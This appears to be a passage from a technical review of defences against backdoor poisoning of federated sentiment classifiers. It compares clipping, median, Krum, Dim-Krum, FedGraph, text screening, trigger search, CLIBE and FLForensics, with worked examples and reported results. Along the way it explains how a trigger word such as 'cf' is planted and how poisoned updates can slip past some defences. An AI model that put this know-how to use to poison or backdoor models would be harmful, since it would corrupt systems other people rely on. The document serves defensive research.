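A server that receives each client's update separately can shrink an update, take a median or leave some clients out, instead of only averaging the updates. Researchers call these methods robust aggregation. They cannot remove a backdoor that is already in the starting model, so they can help only against attacks that come in through clients. A backdoor triggered by an appended word is hard to stop this way because the attack may make a large change to only a few of the model's millions of weights.

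### Five updates in one round

Suppose five clients with equally large datasets train a shared classifier for one round. The four honest clients review different kinds of film, so each changes a different set of 100 weights by 0.1, with no overlap between sets. The poisoned client changes 60 other weights by 0.1 and also changes the weight of "cf" by −0.5. The honest clients never see "cf", so they don't change its weight. Under FedAvg, the weight of "cf" in the shared model changes by −0.1 and each of the other changed weights by 0.02.

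### Limiting the size of updates

Clipping shrinks any update $\Delta_k$ that is longer than a limit $\delta$ and leaves the others as they are:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)$$

The length $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, it is 1.00 for each honest update and 0.92 for the poisoned one, so a limit of 1 leaves them all unchanged. A limit of 0.5 halves the honest changes but only reduces the change to "cf" from −0.5 to −0.27.

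Yoo and Kwak tested clipping on 20 Newsgroups against their attack on the trigger's embedding. A limit of 0.5 did not reduce clean accuracy. It weakened the backdoor slightly during training, but the final success rate was nearly the same. Tighter limits weakened the backdoor further but also lowered clean accuracy. Clipping worked better against a client that trained its whole model on triggered text, which spreads the change over many weights and makes the update longer.

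*BackFed* tested defences on images but not on text. Its sentiment experiment, which put a trigger sentence at the start of each tweet, used no defence. The image results still show how much a defence's performance depends on the attack. Both attacks in this table used a fixed pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious. In the long attack, malicious clients trained on poisoned images whenever the server picked them over 300 rounds. In the other, they all sent enlarged updates in a single round.

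| Combining rule | Success, long attack | Success, enlarged single-round attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Clipping stopped the enlarged updates but did little against the long attack. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, stopped the long attack but did little against the enlarged updates. *BackFed* attributes Krum's failure to the enlarged updates being close to one another, which made them look reliable.

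### Adding noise

The server can also add a random number to every weight after averaging, to try to mask the backdoor. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be as large as the change to "cf", but five times as large as the change to an ordinary weight. Noise also builds up more slowly than a repeated update. If the poisoned client sent the same update for 25 rounds, "cf" would move by −2.5, while the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

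Yoo and Kwak found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 did not reduce clean accuracy. Noise at 0.001 reduced it noticeably, but the backdoor still succeeded about 75% of the time.

Much stronger noise can stop a backdoor by ruining the model. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on large language models. In one comparison, heavy noise reduced the success rate of all five attacks to zero, but the model produced nonsense. Similarly, an attack that aims for negative labels would have a 0% success rate against a sentiment classifier that labels everything positive, so testers should always report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate.

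### Taking the median

With the coordinate-wise median, the server treats each weight separately and uses the middle value of the clients' changes:

$$\Delta_j = \text{median}\left(\Delta_{1,j},\, \Delta_{2,j},\, \dots,\, \Delta_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s change to weight $j$. For "cf" in the example, the five values are −0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the backdoor is removed. The median also removes everything the honest clients learned, because only one client changed each of the other weights. Real clients share much of their vocabulary, but the median still discards what only a minority of them learn.

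Yoo and Kwak found median aggregation effective against their attack. The backdoor became noticeably stronger only when they raised the share of malicious clients to 20%. Their implementation took four to five times as long as ordinary averaging, even though they applied it only to the embeddings. Their software probably caused the slowdown, since *BackFed* measured none with a small image network.

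Zhang and colleagues, whose Dim-Krum experiments are described below, found the median much weaker as a defence. An attack that changed only the trigger word's embedding still succeeded against it 80.73% of the time.

One possible reason for the conflict is that Zhang and colleagues' honest clients also changed the trigger's embedding. Suppose nine honest clients' changes to a weight follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a tenth client sends an extreme value. The median then shifts by about $0.14\sigma$ on average. The shift is zero if honest clients never change that weight, but otherwise the attacker can repeat it every round. Honest clients could have changed the trigger's embedding if a trigger word fell outside the vocabulary, because they would have constantly trained the embedding shared by all unknown words. A tester can rule this out by looking up the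 trigger in the vocabulary.

### Keeping the mutually closest updates

Krum compares whole updates. For each client $i$, the server measures the distance to every other client, then adds up the distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} d_{ij}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' version, the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains $\lceil (n+1)/2\rceil$ of the $n$ clients, including client $i$ itself at distance 0. With ten clients, a neighbourhood has six members. The original Krum uses only the update from the client with the lowest sum, while Multi-Krum averages the updates from everyone in that client's neighbourhood.

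In the five-client example, a neighbourhood has three. Two honest updates differ by 0.1 in 200 weights, so they are $\sqrt{200\times0.01}\approx1.41$ apart. The poisoned update differs from an honest one by 0.1 in 160 weights and by 0.5 in the weight of "cf". Their distance is

$$\sqrt{160\times0.01+0.5^2}\approx1.36$$

The poisoned client's sum is therefore 2.72, while each honest client's is 2.77, so Krum selects the poisoned update and moves "cf" by the full −0.5. Multi-Krum averages it with two honest updates and moves "cf" by −0.17. Both do worse than FedAvg, which moves it by −0.1. The poisoned client changed fewer ordinary weights, which more than offsets the distance added by its change to "cf". Zhang and colleagues' distance measurements on text showed the same pattern.

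A larger change would expose the attacker. If the poisoned client moved "cf" by −1 instead, its distance to an honest client would be 1.61, and Krum would reject it.

### Comparing only the largest differences

Dim-Krum applies the theory of relative backdoor strength. It follows the same steps as Multi-Krum but compares each pair of clients only on the weights where they differ most. If $T_{ij}$ is the set of the $K$ weights with the largest differences between clients $i$ and $j$, the distance becomes

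$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l\in T_{ij}}\left|\Delta_{i,l}-\Delta_{j,l}\right|$$

| Distance used in the example | Two honest clients | Poisoned and honest client |
|---|---:|---:|
| Krum, all weights | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| Dim-Krum, 10 largest differences | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Dim-Krum, single largest difference | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the server uses only the single largest difference, the poisoned client's sum is 1.0 and each honest client's is 0.2. The server keeps three honest clients and leaves "cf" unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared 0.1% of their classifier's weights, or about 8,500.

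They added two further steps. The server carries over 90% of each client's previous sum into the next round, so that suspicion accumulates. After every round except the last, it also adds noise to each weight in proportion to how much the kept clients' updates differ. This noise is a second defence when the filter fails. If the server in the example kept the poisoned client and two honest ones, "cf" would move by −0.17, but the added noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.2.

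### The Dim-Krum experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared these rules on SST-2, IMDB, Amazon reviews and AG-News. Ten clients trained a convolutional text classifier on IID data, and all of them took part in each of the 30 rounds. One client was malicious, and the researchers repeated the experiment with each client in that role.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four datasets. In the first attack, the client changed only the trigger word's embedding. In the second, it trained on texts containing a rare trigger word. The CRFL rule combines a type of median with noise and a limit on the size of the whole model. The last column gives clean accuracy under the second attack.

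| Rule | Word, embedding only | Word, false data | Sentence | Sentence structure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FedAvg | 99.40% | 99.17% | 100.00% | 78.83% | 87.62% |
| Median | 80.73% | 87.78% | 99.85% | 60.10% | 87.68% |
| Krum | 11.49% | 64.20% | 97.45% | 41.64% | 86.72% |
| CRFL | 46.28% | 60.05% | 86.28% | 52.14% | 85.26% |
| Dim-Krum | 13.22% | 15.29% | 22.16% | 22.90% | 84.41% |

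Krum did slightly better than Dim-Krum when the attacker changed only the embedding. An attack confined to one word may need a very large change to that word's embedding, which makes the update stand out even when distance is measured across all parameters. Yoo and Kwak also found Multi-Krum effective against their embedding attack when fewer than 10% of clients were malicious. When the attacker instead trained on false data, Krum failed to stop most word attacks and almost all sentence attacks. Testing Krum only against embedding attacks will therefore overestimate how well it works.

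The 15.29% attack success rate under Dim-Krum may be little more than ordinary error, since the classifier's clean accuracy was 84.41%, meaning it mislabelled 15.59% of ordinary texts. Zhang and colleagues do not report an attack-free baseline, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining success came from the backdoor.

The average also hides differences between runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack success rate was low when Dim-Krum identified the malicious client and high when it did not, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. If the rate were 10% when the defence worked and 95% when it failed, an average of 15.29% would mean that the defence failed in about one run in 16, and the standard deviation would be about 20 points. An operator trains only one model, so the tester should report both the average and how often the defence fails.

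The researchers also removed parts of Dim-Krum to see which ones mattered against the sentence attack. The attack succeeded 22.16% of the time when Dim-Krum compared 0.1% of the weights, 48.07% when it compared 1%, and 99.91% when it compared all of them. The success rate was 52.86% without the carried-over sums and 64.17% without noise, so selecting the right weights is not enough on its own. The noise also accounts for most of the lost accuracy, lowering it from 86.76% to 84.62%.

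Dim-Krum became much weaker when the clients' data differed or more clients were malicious. This result is an average over all four attacks and all four datasets.

| Setting | FedAvg, success | Krum, success | Dim-Krum, success | Dim-Krum, clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One attacker, IID | 94.35% | 53.69% | 18.39% | 84.59% |
| One attacker, non-IID | 92.00% | 69.61% | 57.25% | 78.29% |
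| Two attackers, IID | 97.13% | 74.43% | 24.37% | 84.68% |
| Three attackers, IID | 98.60% | 87.57% | 35.74% | 84.35% |
| Four attackers, IID | 99.07% | 96.28% | 53.68% | 83.97% |

On non-IID data, Dim-Krum let through more than half of the attacks, and its clean accuracy was 7 points below FedAvg's. This is the most worrying result for a real service, where clients' data nearly always differ.

Under Dim-Krum, the word attack succeeded 34.89% of the time against a bidirectional LSTM, more than twice the rate for the convolutional classifier. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the noise for the LSTM because it was more sensitive to changes in its weights. They did not test a transformer.

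The Dim-Krum paper tested attackers who used a trigger word and tried to avoid detection. One left the trigger's embedding unchanged, and others kept their update close to an honest client's. The attacks' success rates stayed between 13% and 18%. The paper suggests that Dim-Krum detects large changes and that its noise hides small ones. These results are encouraging, but an attacker who studied Dim-Krum for longer might do better.

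None of these experiments specifically tests a trigger word at the end of the text. Zhang and colleagues do not say where they inserted the trigger, and they cut texts to 200 words, so longer reviews would lose a trigger added at the end.

### What a certified bound promises

Measured success rates cover only the attacks that someone tried. CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning) aims to provide a certified bound, which is a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a stated strength can change a particular prediction. In each round, the server takes the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, adds noise, and shrinks the model if it exceeds a size limit.

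A simplified calculation shows why noise can support a guarantee. Suppose the server makes many copies of the finished model, adds separate noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and lets them vote on a review. Without an attack, a share $p$ of the copies votes positive. If the attack moves the model's weights by a total distance of at most $D$, the majority is certain to stay positive as long as

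$$D < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the noise level in Zhang and colleagues' CRFL test, the guarantee covers distances up to about 0.023. In the five-client example, FedAvg moves "cf" by 0.1 in a single round, which is already too far. Covering that distance would take noise of at least 0.043, more than twice the average change to an ordinary weight.

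The guarantee would apply to any text, including one that ends in "cf", but only for attacks within the limit. Zhang and colleagues measured CRFL's success against text attacks but did not calculate certificates. They also added no noise to the final model after the last round, so the voting argument would not apply to it directly. Neither Yoo and Kwak nor *BackFed* offers certificates for text. A tester should therefore rely on CRFL's 60.05% rather than on the word "certifiably".

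### Looking for clients that agree too closely

FedGraph uses a different sign of attack. Chen and colleagues argue that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. Their server works in three steps:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between every two updates, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths, and links two clients if the value exceeds 0.8.
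2. It describes each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network.
3. It groups clients with similar descriptions, keeps a group containing more than half of them, and gives the outliers no weight.

Honest clients can form a group without resembling one another. In one of the paper's examples, each of the four malicious clients was linked to the other three, while the six honest clients formed a group because none of them had any links.

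The experiments trained adapters for three seven-billion-parameter language models, with up to four of ten clients malicious. On SST-2, the sentiment test, attack success under FedGraph ranged from 29% to 50%, although the paper's summary claims that FedGraph consistently reduced it to below 10%. The following averages over the three models and five attacks represent the results more fairly.

| SST-2 | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
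|---|---:|---:|
| FedAvg | 39.9% | 67.4% |
| FedGraph | 39.6% | 40.8% |

The trigger added 27.5 points under FedAvg but only 1.2 under FedGraph, so the defence worked much better than the raw rates suggest. The rates were high even without the trigger, possibly because the test included reviews that were already negative. Each test used only 100 examples, so small differences are unreliable.

FedGraph is poorly suited to detecting a single poisoned client, which it caught only 30% to 40% of the time in one test. When no clients are linked, a lone attacker looks exactly like the honest ones. Chen and colleagues note that a single attacker also had little success under FedAvg, with an average success rate of about 10%. That is less reassuring for a small classifier that trains all its weights, because one poisoned client in ten can be enough for the attack to work.

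Even two attackers might escape detection in such a classifier. If a second poisoned client in the five-client example made the same change to "cf" but changed 60 ordinary weights that the first client did not, the cosine similarity between their updates would be $0.25/0.85\approx0.29$, far below 0.8. FedGraph therefore needs a separate test on a small sentiment classifier before anyone uses it to protect one.

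### Honest clients with unusual language

An honest client can send an unusual update because its users write in a dialect, review medical products or mostly complain. Rules that discard outliers may exclude such a client round after round. With ten clients, one of them an attacker, Multi-Krum keeps six, so even if it excludes the attacker, it also excludes three of the nine honest clients. If those three were chosen at random, each honest client would miss a third of the rounds on average, but a client whose users write unusually may miss nearly all of them.

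Dim-Krum's memory could make the server more likely to mistake an unusual honest client for an attacker. When the server carries over 90% of each sum into the next round, a constant difference between two clients eventually grows tenfold, while random variation grows only about 2.3 times. This helps the server recognise a persistent attacker, but it also makes an honest client stand out if its updates always differ from the others'.

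Defences can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. *BackFed* measured this in image experiments on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client is a different writer. Accuracy was 74.8% under FedAvg, 73.3% with clipping, 68.2% with Krum and only 54.1% with the median. In a separate test with a pixel trigger, 83.0% of the updates that Multi-Krum rejected on CIFAR-10 were malicious, against 26.3% on FEMNIST, so about three quarters of the updates it rejected on FEMNIST were honest. This happened even though the server was given the number of malicious updates to expect.

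In text experiments, Yoo and Kwak found that Multi-Krum lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points even when it rejected few clients. Chen and colleagues tested two other filters, FLAME and FreqFed, on language models. Each excluded about half of the honest clients but fewer than a quarter of the malicious ones. FreqFed did far better in the 2026 study of instruction tuning, so its performance evidently depends on the setup. FedGraph excluded only 2.33% of honest clients with four attackers, but about 8% to 14% with one.

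A defence rule can greatly reduce accuracy for one group with little effect on overall accuracy. If 5% of reviews come from one group and accuracy on them falls from 85% to 65%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. A tester should run each rule without an attack, record how often it excludes each client, and measure clean accuracy separately for each group.

### Secure aggregation hides the updates

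Server-side clipping, the median, Krum, Dim-Krum and FedGraph all require each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In a simple version of secure aggregation, two clients agree on a random number, and one adds it to its change while the other subtracts it. If the number is 7.3, an honest client that changes the value for "cf" by 0 sends 7.3, and a poisoned client that changes it by −0.5 sends −7.8. The server can't work out either client's change from these numbers, but their sum is still −0.5.

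*BackFed* avoids the conflict by assuming that a trustworthy server can see every update unencoded. A tester has to check whether the real system meets this assumption. If it doesn't, the server can still add noise to the total. It can also ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client can ignore the request unless the protocol requires it to prove that it complied.

Another compromise is to reveal the totals of small groups and compare those. This gives up some privacy and weakens detection. When a poisoned client is averaged with one honest client, the backdoor's shift halves, but the random spread shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A relative backdoor strength of 3 therefore drops to about 2.1, and the chance of a detection error for a single weight rises from 3% to about 12%. Rejecting a suspicious pair also discards the honest client's update.

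### Choosing a rule

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client may enlarge its update | Clipping | Success fell from 99.4% to 0.0% on images in *BackFed* | Does little against updates of normal length |
| A client may change only the trigger's embedding | Krum or Multi-Krum | 11.49% success with Krum in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Lets through many attacks that use false data |
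| Honest clients never use the trigger word | Median on the embeddings | Effective in Yoo and Kwak's tests | 80.73% success in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and rare honest words are lost too |
| One client in ten may train on false data, and client data are similar | Dim-Krum | 15.29% success with a trigger word | About 3 points of accuracy, and occasional runs in which it fails |
| Several clients may train adapters on the same backdoor | FedGraph | The trigger added only 1.2 points on SST-2 in Chen and colleagues' tests | Misses most lone attackers |
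| Clients use very different language | Mild clipping, with other rules tested separately for each group | Clipping cost only 1.5 points on FEMNIST | Weak protection, while Dim-Krum let through 57.25% of attacks on non-IID data |
| Secure aggregation hides individual updates | Noise on the total, or clipping that clients can prove | No test on a sentiment classifier | Noise weak enough to preserve accuracy may not stop the backdoor |
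| The starting model may contain a backdoor | Checks on the model and its training text | Honest updates give these rules nothing to reject | No combining rule in this table is designed to remove it |

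## Defences that examine the text or the trained model

If the server cannot pick out a poisoned update, clients can still screen their text before training, the service can check each review before classifying it, and the server can examine the finished model for a backdoor. Most of these methods don't require the clients' individual updates, so they also work under secure aggregation.

### Screening the text before training

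Chen and Li (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have every client run three checks before it trains:

1. **Readability.** The client calculates each text's Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences get longer and words gain syllables. It removes texts that score more than about two standard deviations below its average.
2. **Word frequency.** The client ignores very common words such as "the" and looks for other words that occur unusually often. With a probability of 60%, it alters a text containing one, usually by substituting a synonym and sometimes by inserting or deleting words.
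3. **Word sequences.** The client counts runs of neighbouring words, called n-grams, and removes the texts with the most unusually frequent ones, up to 10% of its data.

Chen and Li simulated ten clients, and the server picked four in each round. Their attacks inserted rare words such as "cf", inserted a sentence about a 3D film, or rewrote the text in another style. The target label was positive, and the triggers could appear anywhere in the text. The table shows attack success rates without screening and with all three checks.

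| Dataset | Rare words | Sentence | Style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 100% → 8.9% | 99.1% → 33.1% | 81.7% → 48.0% |
| Sentiment140 | 99.9% → 26.0% | 96.5% → 41.6% | 79.9% → 50.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 91.0% → 9.9% | 100% → 8.8% | 79.2% → 40.0% |
| Yelp | 98.6% → 5.1% | 98.0% → 5.1% | 81.6% → 43.2% |

In the rare-word tests, screening changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The remaining attack success rate of 8.9% on SST-2 is close to the model's ordinary error rate. Against the sentence attack on SST-2, the n-gram check alone worked better than all three checks together, reducing the success rate to 18.8%.

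It is also unclear why the readability check works. The score is

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A 20-word sentence with 30 syllables scores 59.6 on the Flesch reading-ease formula. Appending the one-syllable word "cf" raises the score to 60.6, so the check should be slightly less likely to remove the poisoned copy than the original. Yet on Yelp this check alone cut the rare-word attack's success rate from 98.6% to 8.0%. Chen and Li attribute this to the trigger's unnatural word combinations, which the formula does not measure. A repeat of the experiment should record which texts each check removes.

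Screening can help an honest client that has collected someone else's false reviews, but an attacker who controls the client's software can skip the checks. The low success rates in the table therefore depend on the poisoned clients screening their data too. Screening is also less useful on a phone with few reviews, where a single "cf" looks like any other rare word.

### Finding the words that move the model

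Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-Based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, use a poisoned model to find the poisoned text. They designed the method against their own earlier attack, which used trigger sentences. The defender trains an LSTM on the suspect data and then scores each word by how much it changes the hidden state, the vector that summarises the text read so far:

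$$f(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert_\infty + \lVert h_m - h_m^{(-i)}\rVert_\infty$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state after word $i$, $h_m$ is the final state, and $h_m^{(-i)}$ is the final state after the defender deletes word $i$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any one entry of the vector. In a forward-only LSTM, the two terms are equal for a suffix, because deleting the last word leaves the state before it.

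The defender keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. For each combination of keyword and label, the defender then records the average score $\bar f$ and the number of texts $N$. The prime suspect is the keyword with the highest value of

$$\bar f \cdot \log_{10} N \cdot \log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts. The two logarithms keep a word that scored highly in only a few texts from winning. With 25,000 reviews, their product is about 11.1 for a keyword found in 500 texts and 4.3 for one found in five. The defender removes every text that has the suspect among its keywords and trains a new model on the rest.

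Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on IMDB. For each trigger, the number of poisoned texts was 2% of the number of clean ones. The method removed at least 98% of the poisoned texts for every trigger. Retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 98.0–99.8% to 9.7–14.7%, about the error rate of a model that was never poisoned. When there was no attack, the method removed 0.92% of the reviews, and retraining lowered accuracy from 86.66% to 85.85%.

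In a federation, nobody holds all the training text. A client could use the shared model to score its own data, but a trigger that occurs in only one of its texts would always get a value of zero, because $\log_{10} 1 = 0$. Clients could pool their counts and scores instead of their texts, although a list of rare keywords might reveal names or other private details.

### Removing improbable words from incoming reviews

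ONION, a defence by Qi and colleagues, checks each text before the classifier sees it. As Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, describe it, ONION treats trigger words as outliers. It deletes one word at a time and measures the effect on perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

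If deleting a word lowers the perplexity by more than a chosen threshold, the defender treats the word as a trigger and removes it.

Suppose a language model gives every word of a ten-word review a probability of 1 in 50, so the perplexity is 50. An attacker appends "cf", which has a probability of one in a million under the model, and the perplexity rises to 123. Deleting "cf" lowers it by 73. Deleting an ordinary word usually makes the sentence less natural, so the perplexity stays about the same or rises. With the threshold set at a drop of 20, ONION would remove only "cf", and the classifier would receive the original review.

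The same suffix is much harder to spot in a long review. After 200 words with the same probabilities, "cf" raises the perplexity only from 50 to 52.5. A threshold of 20 would not catch it, and a threshold of 2 would probably remove many harmless words from short reviews. The defender can avoid this by calculating perplexity over the last sentence or two rather than the whole review.

A fluent suffix sentence has no single improbable word for ONION to delete. If the attacker appends "I watched this 3D movie", deleting "3D" leaves a normal sentence, and deleting "watched" leaves a worse one. ONION would have to delete the whole sentence, but many genuine reviews contain similar sentences. Zeng and colleagues also describe an attack in which a language model writes a different continuation for each review, so the suffix has no fixed words.

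ONION can also remove rare words that matter to the review, such as product names, slang or misspellings. It leaves the backdoor in the model, so the service has to check every review. A 200-word review takes 201 perplexity calculations. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Chen and Dai measured how well ONION works, so a tester should report the attack success rate and clean accuracy with the filter on.

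### Deleting the end of the review

A simpler check is to classify each review twice, once as it stands and once without its last few tokens. If the trigger "cf" has changed the label from positive to negative, deleting it restores the positive label, and the service can hold the review for a person to read.

Deleting the last few tokens can also change the label of an honest review, because many honest reviews end with their verdict. "Great cast, lovely photography, clever script. Still hated it" is negative, but without its last three words it looks positive. Suppose a service receives 5,000 honest negative reviews and five positive ones that end in "cf". If deleting three tokens changes the label of 3% of the honest reviews, a check that flags such changes produces 150 false alarms and at most five real ones.

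A defender can distinguish most false alarms from real triggers by repeating the deletion on an independent classifier. Deleting "Still hated it" should change the independent classifier's label too, whereas deleting "cf" should change only the backdoored model's label. The defender also has to choose how many tokens to delete. Three are enough to remove "cf" but not most trigger sentences, and deleting more causes more false alarms. The check also misses triggers that appear earlier in the review.

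### Searching the model for a trigger

The methods for incoming reviews leave the backdoor in place, so it is better to find it before deployment. With an image model, a defender can use gradients to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $y_t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, that minimise

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

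Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for predicting $y_t$, and the last term penalises large masks. Making a model without a backdoor give every image the same label usually takes a large change to the images. If a small patch is enough for one label but not for the others, that label is probably the backdoor's target.

Words cannot change gradually like pixels, so a text search uses mixtures of words. The defender adds one or more empty places to each review, at the end when looking for a suffix, and fills each with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

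$$e = \sum_v p_v E_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

$E_v$ is the embedding of word $v$, and $p_v$ is its share of the mixture. The defender can use gradients to adjust the numbers $z_v$ so that the model predicts the target label. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates the mixture on fewer words, until one word fills each position. This is much faster than trying every word in turn, and searching several positions together can find a trigger such as "cf bb" that a search of single words would miss.

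According to Zeng and colleagues, PICCOLO and DBS, two defences that examine the trained model, are excellent at detecting fixed word triggers. PICCOLO scores a model by how often the words it recovers change the model's label, and DBS scores it by how low the loss gets.

The results are harder to interpret for sentiment classifiers. With only two labels, the defender can hardly tell whether one is unusually easy to reach. Adding a word such as "awful" can also turn many positive reviews negative in an unpoisoned model. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar problem with toxic-comment detectors, for which PICCOLO often found words that changed the labels assigned by unpoisoned models. A person should therefore read the recovered words and test them on an unpoisoned classifier.

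### Testing the weights instead of the words

Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for triggers with no fixed words, such as a writing style or a machine-written continuation. It looks for a backdoor by slightly changing the model's weights, because a small change can switch on a backdoor even when the text contains no trigger. The test has four steps:

1. The defender collects texts that the model confidently labels positive. Zeng and colleagues took theirs from WikiText, so they needed no private reviews.
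2. Using up to 80 of these texts, the defender adjusts the weights of one attention layer, within a strict limit, until the model labels them negative.
3. The defender runs the altered model on the remaining texts and calculates how far each one's negative score exceeds its positive score.
4. If these differences lie close together, the change has carried over to new texts in the same way, which suggests a backdoor.

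To measure how close together they lie, the defender sorts the differences into intervals of width 0.5 and calculates the entropy, where $q_i$ is the share in interval $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

A low entropy means most differences fall into a few intervals. Zeng and colleagues call a model backdoored if the entropy is below 2.0. In one example from toxicity detection, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one. The defender repeats the test for every pair of labels, which in a sentiment classifier means only positive to negative and negative to positive.

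Zeng and colleagues tested 40 backdoored BERT models for each kind of trigger on SST-2. The table shows how many each method detected.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine-written continuation | 40 | 35 | 19 |
| Writing style | 40 | 13 | 6 |
| Sentence structure | 30 | 3 | 4 |

CLIBE wrongly flagged one of the 40 clean models in each comparison. In conference slides on *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adding it to a trigger search reduced the share of missed backdoors that use long fixed phrases from 30% to 20%.

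Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found one that probably contains a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of one in 40, the scan would flag about one clean model by chance, so the flag alone is weak evidence. However, they say they sent the platform detailed evidence of that model's behaviour. They did not test models from federated training, where averaging may leave a weaker backdoor. CLIBE works only on transformers and needs some clean models to tune its settings.

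### Tracing clients from one misclassified text

If a backdoored model is already in use, a single triggered review may be enough to find the clients responsible. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method called FLForensics for this purpose. The server saves the shared model and every client's update at regular intervals during training. When someone reports a triggered text $x$ with the wrong label $y$, the server gives each client $k$ an influence score:

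$$s_k = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x,y;w_t)^\top \Delta_{k,t}$$

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part, $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate, and $\Delta_{k,t}$ is the client's update. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong label more likely for this text.

An honest client with mostly negative reviews can also get a high score, because its updates make the negative label more likely for almost any text. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_k$, for a random text with the same label. Such an honest client scores high on both texts, while a poisoned client scores high only on the triggered one. The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores, keeps the groups with a positive average $s$, and compares each kept group's ratio of average $s'$ to average $s$ with the ratio for all the kept clients. It treats groups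 at or below the overall ratio as malicious.

Suppose 20 poisoned clients average 4 on the triggered text and 0.5 on the random one, and 20 honest clients with many complaints average 2 on both. The overall ratio of the random total to the triggered total is $50/120\approx0.42$. The server flags the poisoned group, whose ratio is 0.125, and clears the honest group, whose ratio is 1.

For the sentiment test, Jia and colleagues divided 72,491 tweets from Sentiment140 among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The malicious clients copied their tweets, replaced two neighbouring words in each copy with "debug FLpoisoning" and labelled the copies negative. They did not enlarge their updates. All clients took part in each of 1,500 rounds under FedAvg, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time.

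FLForensics identified all 20 malicious clients from one misclassified tweet and wrongly flagged two of the 80 honest ones. Without the second score, it would have flagged ten honest clients. FLDetector, which checks for inconsistent updates during training, classified only two of the 100 clients correctly. Jia and colleagues explain that FLDetector cannot detect clients who poison their data but otherwise train normally.

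These results are promising, but they are based on a single tweet and a large group of attackers. Jia and colleagues did not test shares of malicious clients below 10% because they considered such attacks ineffective, although Yoo and Kwak's word trigger worked with far fewer. The grouping step also required at least seven clients per group, so a lone poisoned client could not form one. FLForensics can still flag clients outside any group, but this needs to be tested separately in a small federation.

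The method also needs a text that contains the trigger. If any group has a positive average score, the rule flags at least one group, even when the misclassification was an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues propose first checking whether the two scores are similar within every suspicious group, which would suggest an ordinary mistake. In an image test, this check recognised 48 of 50 triggered inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

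In the Sentiment140 test, the server saved the updates from every tenth round, which took about 3 GB. That schedule suits clients that take part constantly, but it can miss one that takes part only occasionally. If a client sends five poisoned updates at random times, there is a 59% chance that the server saves none of them ($0.9^5\approx0.59$). Saving every round avoids this but takes ten times the storage. The server also needs to see individual updates, so the method does not work under secure aggregation, and the saved updates become a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server.

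### Repairing the model

A service that knows the trigger is "cf" can delete the word from incoming reviews while it repairs the model. The best-supported repair is to remove the poisoned text or clients and retrain. Chen and Dai's results show that this works for text in centralised training. Jia and colleagues tested it in federated learning, but only on images and on an attack without an added trigger. Retraining without the flagged clients reduced that attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and clean accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%.

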